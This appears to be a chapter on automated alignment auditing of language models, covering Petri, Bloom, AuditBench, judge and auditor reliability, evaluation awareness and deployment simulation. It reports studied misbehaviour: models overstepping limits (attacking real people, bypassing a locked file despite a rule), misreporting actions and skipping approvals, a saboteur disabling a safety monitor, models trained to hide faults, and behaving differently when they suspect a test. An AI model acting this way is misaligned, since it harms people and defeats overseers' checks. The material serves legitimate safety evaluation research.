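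The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of attempts in which the target shows the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues counted an attempt as showing the behaviour if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10. They measured four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each pair of behaviour and model. If Petri found that the payment assistant obeys emails that seem to come from an employee on leave, Bloom could produce a hundred versions of that scenario with different employees, excuses and amounts.

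The measured rate of a behaviour depends heavily on which model runs the test conversations. Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary model with the same model instructed to become more and more excitable during a conversation. The two models' average scores differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about six when other models ran the same scenarios. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

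Comparisons between targets are more reliable, but not always. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work when acting as judges, then changed the settings and ranked them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the models running the evaluation reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased almost every time, but the order of the other three changed. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings with every result, and a rate reported without them is of little use.

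### How many attempts a search needs

Suppose one attempt brings out a behaviour with probability q. It fails to do so with probability 1 − q, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If a behaviour appears in a fraction q of attempts, testers need N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q) attempts, rounded up, to have a chance P of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts, an 80% chance takes ln(0.2) / ln(0.99) = 160.1, which rounds up to 161 attempts.

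| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for an 80% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 16 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |

A behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts to find. The main argument for automation is that no finance team would write 1,609 fraudulent conversations by hand.

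The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real scenarios differ. Suppose one seed in a hundred always makes the assistant pay and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1%, and 161 seeds picked at random from a large pool still have an 80% chance of including one that works. But a tester who picks a single seed and runs it 161 times has only a 1% chance of success. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently brought out the behaviour, others consistently failed to, and those in between gave unstable scores. A tester searching for failures should therefore spend most attempts on new scenarios and save repetition for measuring scenarios that have already worked.

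The auditor agent can go back and use what one attempt revealed in the next. This also breaks the assumption, but in a more helpful way, because a good auditor agent should need fewer attempts than the table shows.

After a test brings out the behaviour, the judge also has to recognise it. If the judge recognises half of the cases, the probability of finding the behaviour in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance of finding it at least once requires 322 attempts.

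### Why an elicitation rate is not a failure rate in use

Suppose that in a Bloom test, the payment assistant pays forged invoices in 30% of attempts. Every conversation in the test contained a forgery, and the auditor agent was trying to get it paid, so the 30% is not an estimate of the share of the company's payments that will go to criminals.

To estimate the failure rate in use, the team also needs to know how often such situations arise. If the company handles 50,000 invoices a year and one in 5,000 is forged, it will receive ten forgeries a year. If the assistant pays 30% of them, the company loses money three times a year, a failure rate of 0.006% per invoice. This calculation assumes that real criminals write as well as the auditor agent does. The true rate could be higher if the assistant makes a common mistake that no scenario includes.

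The mix of seeds affects the score in the same way. For example, a team could halve a model's deception score by adding enough seeds on unrelated topics, such as recipes. In January 2026, Anthropic ran each target on 181 seeds with two auditor models and had three judges score every transcript, which produced 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic still described the scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with each other, because they depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

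Scoring is also complicated when the auditor goes back to an earlier point in a conversation and starts a new branch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its tests for research sabotage on Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) count results in three ways: on the last branch of a conversation, on any branch, and as an average over all branches. If the assistant pays the criminal on the first branch and refuses on the next two, the failure rates are 0%, 100% and 33%, respectively.

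For deliberate attacks, though, a rate under search is closer to what the company needs to know, because a criminal who can send unlimited emails is also searching. The same formula applies. If each forged email has a 1% chance of working, 161 of them have an 80% chance of getting at least one payment. Whether anything stops the criminal after the tenth attempt therefore matters more than the average rate.

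### Testing the auditors by planting faults

If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no serious faults, or the audit may have missed them. Researchers can separate these explanations by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

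The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which methods work, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Researchers therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start over each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might have done worse on a new one.

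Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing models to adopt ten unusual behaviours, hiding those instructions from the auditor agent and the judge, and comparing the results with those from ordinary models. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and in the transcripts the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

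In January 2026, an auditing game tested the procedure that Anthropic had used before releasing a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two others without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. One researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

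Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Most of the evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, which the judge had usually flagged correctly. In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing safety monitor and did so by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. But all five models misbehaved in various ways, so a few transcripts of clear sabotage barely changed the averages, and the written summary omitted them. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. High scores for "bizarre" behaviour were especially useful.

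This is strong evidence for having people read the worst cases, but weaker evidence that audits catch saboteurs, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to hide from an audit. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, from February 2026, replaced the single game with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and a third slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

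Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, and gave one of each pair a stronger form of this training that also penalised past confessions. Before this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of tests, and those that had learned from conversations in about 9%. After the stronger form, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

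The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target in each of 13 set-ups.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
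| Chat, and a helper that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat, and an adjustment to the target's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

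The helper is a second model that writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the same methods were no better than plain chat, because the investigator didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The adjustment for honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. The investigator also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for flattery and missed the answer.

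Tools that read the target's internal workings had mixed results. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool helped the investigator discover a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. With two of the helpers, however, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 runs.

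Haiku 4.5 is an old, small model as of December 2026, and a current investigator would probably find more. The differences between groups of targets are likely to matter for longer. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the gap came purely from how the models had learned them.

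Nobody knows which group is most like a model with a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces inside a model, so planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise gradually and affect many behaviours. But a model with a natural fault may not have been trained to conceal it, which would make the fault easier to find.

The game is also easier for the investigator than a real audit would be. The investigator can assume there is a planted behaviour to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. A real auditor who reported nine false faults in a product would lose future work. The 58% is therefore useful for choosing tools, but it doesn't measure the share of real faults that an audit will catch.

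Researchers also find failures that nobody planted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. But without a complete list of a model's failures, researchers cannot count the ones that testing missed.

### When the judge is wrong

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means an identical ordering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. The judges agreed with people most often on very low and very high scores, which are the ones that matter for a threshold. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5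 often gave the same transcript different scores on repeated readings, while the Claude models almost never did.

Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It will flag 18 transcripts with sabotage and about 40 without. In an extreme case, Souly and colleagues' judge flagged possible sabotage by the models they tested, but every flagged case they reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

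Missed failures are harder to discover, since few people read transcripts with good scores. In a project described below, a judge recorded two conversations as refusals because the target had presented its harmful work in the language of safety, and the researchers noticed only when they checked by hand. A judge may also overlook the same problems as the target. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Petri's judges are often based on the same models as the targets and may inherit biases, such as a preference for certain styles of response. Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did in January 2026, reduces this risk.

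A judge can also refuse to score a transcript. Meridian Labs' current version of Petri then keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank. A judge is probably most likely to refuse the most harmful transcripts, so a team that averages only the available scores may leave out the worst cases. Unscored transcripts should be among the first that a person reads.

Some questions don't need a judge. Gupta and colleagues say Bloom is poorly suited to checking objective facts, such as whether code works. Whether the assistant sent money to an unapproved account is also an objective fact, and checking the log of payment calls can be more reliable than asking any model.

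### When the auditor agent is the problem

Most auditor agents are models trained to be helpful and avoid harm, so they are often bad at playing malicious users. They may refuse the role or give up after the target's first refusal. The target then gets a good score because it was not properly tested.

Song and Qi (*ANCHOR*, July 2026) studied this problem by building a much more persistent auditor agent and testing whether agents would assist with serious crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 79% of conversations when Petri ran the audit with an ordinary auditor model, and in none when ANCHOR ran it. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. Song and Qi attribute the difference to ANCHOR's whole design, so refusals by the auditor agent account for only part of it. Petri was also designed mainly to find subtler misbehaviour than open assistance with crime.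 Still, a team that relied on the 79% figure would have badly underestimated what a determined user could get the model to do.

Before trusting a low elicitation rate, testers should find out how hard the auditor agent tried to elicit the behavior. They can count the attempts it refused or abandoned and report them separately. They can also run it against a model with a known weakness. If the auditor can't get a model that is easily deceived to pay a forged invoice, its failure with a second model is little evidence that the second model is safe.

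An auditor agent's mistakes can also reveal that a scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues found that, without enough guidance, the open-source version of Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and write messages that no real user would send. To keep the target from recognising the test, testers can make it more realistic, for example by running the target inside the software it uses in deployment, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does for coding agents.

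Making a scenario more realistic can lower a model's score without showing that the model behaves better. When Anthropic made its scenarios more natural, several target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. In the transcripts, some appeared to have missed the temptation rather than resisted it, because it now came later and among more ordinary material.

Made-up tools are also limited to the behavior that the auditor agent generates. A real payment service might accept a transfer, time out and then complete it twice. An auditor agent is unlikely to simulate this failure without having been exposed to an example, so a team still needs tests on a copy of the real service.

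Finally, the auditor agent can push so hard that the result reveals little about the target. Souly and colleagues told their auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned harmless tasks into troubling ones. One task, intended as an ordinary comparison, was to improve a model's mathematics. The auditor changed it to training the model to solve students' homework instead of teaching them, and some targets refused to help. When the researchers removed the pressure to find misalignment, they could see how the targets responded to the task itself.

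A scenario can also determine the outcome in advance. If the auditor agent tells the payment assistant that a hospital will lose power without an immediate payment, and that nobody is available to approve it, every choice looks bad. In one of Bloom's first four tests, the target was explicitly told to commit sabotage. That was legitimate because Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could do so undetected, but the result can't show whether a model would sabotage anything on its own. A fair test of what the assistant will do needs at least one acceptable option, such as asking a person and waiting.

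### Seeds and the limits of imagination

Even a good auditor agent starts from somebody's idea. Most of Petri's original seeds gave the target a chance to commit dramatic sabotage, and AuditBench showed the effect of this choice of seeds. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified the models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone.

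Having a model write the seeds, as Bloom does, produces more of them, but they reflect that model's tendencies. Gupta and colleagues asked several models for political questions that could expose bias. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. A target could look balanced or biased depending on which model wrote the test.

Seed writers can also narrow the search by keeping only the seeds that work. Anthropic advises thinking broadly, drawing on real incidents and other people's research, trying rough seeds on a few models and dropping those that seem unlikely to be informative. It sometimes includes older models in these trials because they misbehave more readily. This is an efficient way to learn whether a seed can work at all, but it favours seeds that expose the faults of older models. The finance team would do well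 to keep a few plausible seeds that have never found a failure and run them again whenever the vendor changes the model.

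## When the model can tell it is being tested

A scenario test is evidence about the payment assistant only if the assistant treats a forged invoice in a simulated mailbox as it would in a real one. Language models can often tell the difference. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested.

A little algebra shows how badly this can distort a result. Suppose the assistant suspects a test in a share a of test runs and in a share b of real cases. It pays forged invoices at a rate s when it suspects a test and at a rate u when it doesn't. The tests then measure a failure rate of as + (1 − a)u, while the rate in use is bs + (1 − b)u. The difference between them is

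(a − b)(s − u).

Suppose the assistant suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 5% of real cases. If it pays 1% of forgeries when suspicious and 10% otherwise, its failure rate is 1.9% in tests but 9.55% in use. If suspicion instead makes it careless, so that it pays 10% of forgeries when suspicious and 1% otherwise, its failure rate is 9.1% in tests but 1.45% in use.

The error is zero if a equals b or s equals u. Testers can try to make a equal to b by building tests that look like real use. Developers can try to make s equal to u by training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Most of the remedies that researchers tried in 2026 address the difference between a and b, which is easier to measure than the difference between s and u.

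### Better behaviour or worse

A model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception and aware of evaluations could look harmless in tests and act differently after release. Tests could also make a model look safer than it is without any deception, if the model is more careful with requests that look like traps.

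A model can also behave worse because it concludes that nothing around it is real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

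But the mistaken belief explains only part of the behaviour. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake in a test can make the same mistake in real use.

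Sometimes the testers cause the mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either could explain the lower failure rate, but of the two, only better training lowers u in the algebra above.

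### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model can recognise a test from the task, such as a request to make another AI less willing to report wrongdoing. It can also recognise one from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously invented results.

In a case study for UK AISI published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues separated clues in the task from clues in the environment. They took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each. Then they ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, built on Petri with copies of the real software's tools and pattern of requests. Since the tasks matched, a model could tell the simulation from the real record only by the environment.

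When shown one real and one simulated example, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other models did worse than chance. In a direct comparison on sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's version less test-like than ordinary Petri 74% of the time.

Even in more realistic settings, the models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary coding work. These scenarios gave the model an opportunity to undermine safety research inside an AI company. In their explanations, the models often cited the high stakes and the sensitive subject, which no improvement to the tools will remove.

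Souly and colleagues argue that awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable but weakens the evidence less, because the same task should raise the same suspicion in real use. An email saying "the director has approved this, please tell nobody" may look like a test to the payment assistant, but real criminals write such emails too, so a and b could be nearly equal for that scenario. The argument is weaker where the real situation supplies reassurance that the test lacks, such as three years of genuine correspondence with the supplier.

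Souly and colleagues also counted how often the models raised the possibility of a test without prompting. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so we can conclude little from this result.

A model can mention that it might be in a test without being convinced of it. The models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. Petri can also hide awareness by accident. When the target becomes suspicious, the auditor agent may go back and try again, so the final version of the conversation is one in which the target did not voice suspicion.

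A researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused at first, objecting to tricking models about their situation, but agreed after the researcher wrote an explanation of why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 read the explanation and still refused.

### What models write and what they can detect

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers compared tests with real traffic on a much larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used three measures to examine GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations and in a mix of public and private tests covering mathematics, coding, cheating and scheming.

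| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2's written reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2's written reasoning considers how someone will check or grade its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy mostly relied on crude cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It misclassified real conversations largely when users were doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities. Williams and colleagues found no stated awareness of alignment testing in the capability tests, as one would expect.

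The large gap between the first two rows does not prove that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test but rarely said so. The separate copy had only a direct question to answer, while the model in the test was busy with a task. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat stated awareness as a lower bound and detection on request as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 in alignment tests, the true recognition rate could be almost anywhere between 1% and 100%.

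Even the lower bound is high for some newer models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 26.8%, because the tests and models differed and considering a possibility is a looser criterion than stating it as a fact. But an evaluator who gets a clean result from this model can hardly assume that it believed the scenario was real.

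Anthropic has also examined its models' internals for signs that they recognize a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

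Cheema objects that the company says very little about what those choices were. The audit results are much too favourable if awareness led Mythos 5.2 to refuse a harmful request in 43% of audits, but they may be too harsh if it led the model to play along with a scenario it considered fake. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic published something like *a* but left out *s − u*.

### Who the model thinks is asking

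Models also adjust their behaviour to other things they infer about their situation, including who the user is. Coding agents often have the user's email address in their context. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of how the address affects their behaviour.

For *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers as the first group, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. They put each user's email address and a short note about them where Claude Code would see both, then set tasks unrelated to the user, such as grading an answer or predicting how the model itself would act in an ethical dilemma.

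On average, the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The effect was much larger for some individuals. Confidence fell by 5 percentage points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. On borderline requests, Claude reasoned before answering in 19% of cases for ordinary users and 51% for Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. It was 14 percentage points more likely to treat requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious.

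Only 23 of the 280 identities were AI safety researchers, but they included the five with the largest overall effect. The people most likely to test a model are therefore among those for whom it behaves least typically. A tester who uses their real name could get results that don't apply to other users.

The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 of them were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically clear in 16. But when they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the largest shift was for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th.

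Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the comparison across models, GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of transcripts and Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

None of the shifts was obviously harmful, and several of the tasks measured only a model's predictions about itself. The study still exposes a weakness in ordinary tests, which tend to use made-up names and companies. If the payment assistant behaves differently towards the company's real finance director, a test with an invented director will miss the difference.

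### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real use. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
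3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each known kind and count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures of awareness. For detection on request, the traditional tests differed from real traffic by a factor of 18 or 19.

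Deployment simulation is unusual among safety tests because its last step can publicly show that its predictions were wrong. Williams and colleagues tried it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They studied the other three releases retrospectively.

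The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 pairings of a model release with a kind of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation.

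Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the score they had chosen in advance. It did well where rates had changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

When a rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, deployment simulation also predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across the releases. OpenAI's usual method uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only some of the categories. In those categories, deployment simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual method 54%, barely better than chance. A release team should not treat the 92% as its confidence in any one forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will move by a factor of 1.5 or more.

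The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later check showed that deployment simulation would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, so any remaining error had to come from the replay software. That software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause.

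### New uses, rare events and tools

Replayed traffic contains only what people asked an earlier model to do. If a new model can make payments and the old one could not, last month's conversations will not include forged invoices for it to pay. OpenAI's main study also left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, and the payment assistant would fall into all three groups.

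Simulations can easily miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards. This can help only if the past traffic being sampled includes the kind of conversation that triggers the failure.

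Agents add a further difficulty because their next step depends on files, accounts and services that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live payment service would solve this, but the tests would then make real payments. Testers usually have another model simulate the tools' replies instead, as Petri does.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook simulated sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. A similar simulator for the payment assistant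 would need the mailbox and supplier register as they stood at the time, and a record of the bank service's actual replies.

### What outsiders can replay

Few outside auditors have access to a million private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in exchange for free access. They replayed 100,000 of these for each of three models.

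| | Recent private conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecast | factor of 1.75 | factor of 2.44 |
| Available to outside auditors | rarely | yes |

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. This is modest, but surprisingly good given that the conversations were with models several generations old. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

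Old conversations written by real people may still be better for testing than new model-generated ones. UK AISI studied how people find out whether they are talking to an AI and found that people's questions were far more varied than those a model generated. Tests built on model-generated questions will therefore tend to understate how much users vary.

Outsiders can test agents starting from real sessions that programmers have made public. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut each of 100 public coding sessions at a suitable point and had an auditor agent continue it. For each session, the auditor wrote up to three more user messages and made up the tools' replies. The judges scored only what the target did after the cut.

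Because most of the transcript is real, the auditor agent has much less to invent. A judge model compared 90 of these continued sessions with other real sessions and rated the continued one more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched originals and 29% when Petri built the same scenarios from scratch. A scan of all 900 audits found five in which the target voiced some doubt about whether the situation was real and none in which it asserted that it was a test. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

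The method also found misbehaviour in one scenario where the agent had to change a file that turned out to be locked. The three targets, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got around the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against this, two of them stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 audits. In one run, the model called the rule "a hard constraint" and then began working around it.

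The realism scores should be treated with caution because they rest on only ten original sessions, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that was also the auditor agent. The sessions all came from Claude Code, but none of the targets was a Claude model. A target could have detected that it had not written the earlier messages attributed to it, and nobody checked for this. In some runs, the target also never came across the temptation, so its good behaviour there does not show that it would have resisted.

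The choice of judge may matter a great deal, because a strong target may recognize a test that a weaker judge finds realistic. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each target compared its own Petri audits with real conversations. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the audit as more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Making invented scenarios harder to spot

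Testers have to invent some scenarios because they have no real conversation to start from. For example, nobody has a stock of genuine sessions in which an agent could sabotage its employer's research. In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues published two techniques for making invented scenarios more convincing.

Critique refinement uses a separate copy of the target to make the auditor agent's moves look more like real use. Before each move, the auditor agent drafts four possible next moves. The copy explains what would make each draft look more like real use, the auditor agent revises it, and the copy keeps either the original or the revision, whichever looks more genuine. After two rounds of this, the four remaining drafts compete in a knockout, and the winner goes into the conversation.

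The researchers then showed the target a finished audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the target could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Target | Audit wins with Petri alone | Audit wins with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

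The improvement is large relative to the starting point, but Opus 4.8 still picked the real conversation 93% of the time. None of the four is among the strongest models of December 2026, which may well do better.

The other technique, DISH, is the method behind Petri Dish. It runs the target inside real software such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, DISH raised the share of wins from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three targets were too small to be statistically clear. Combining the techniques worked best for every target and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%.

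Greater realism changed which failures appeared. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst scores came largely from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The refined scenarios were less extreme and usually included a person the model could reach, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the refined scenarios. It had refused blatantly harmful requests, but went along with the same kind of harm inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps, both of which matter if an agent is allowed to pay invoices.

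The refined audits also followed their instructions less closely, because the most natural next message often doesn't lead to anything dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1 for keeping to the intended scenario, GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Most of the drop was due to GPT-5.5's criticisms, which mentioned the purpose of the scenario in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

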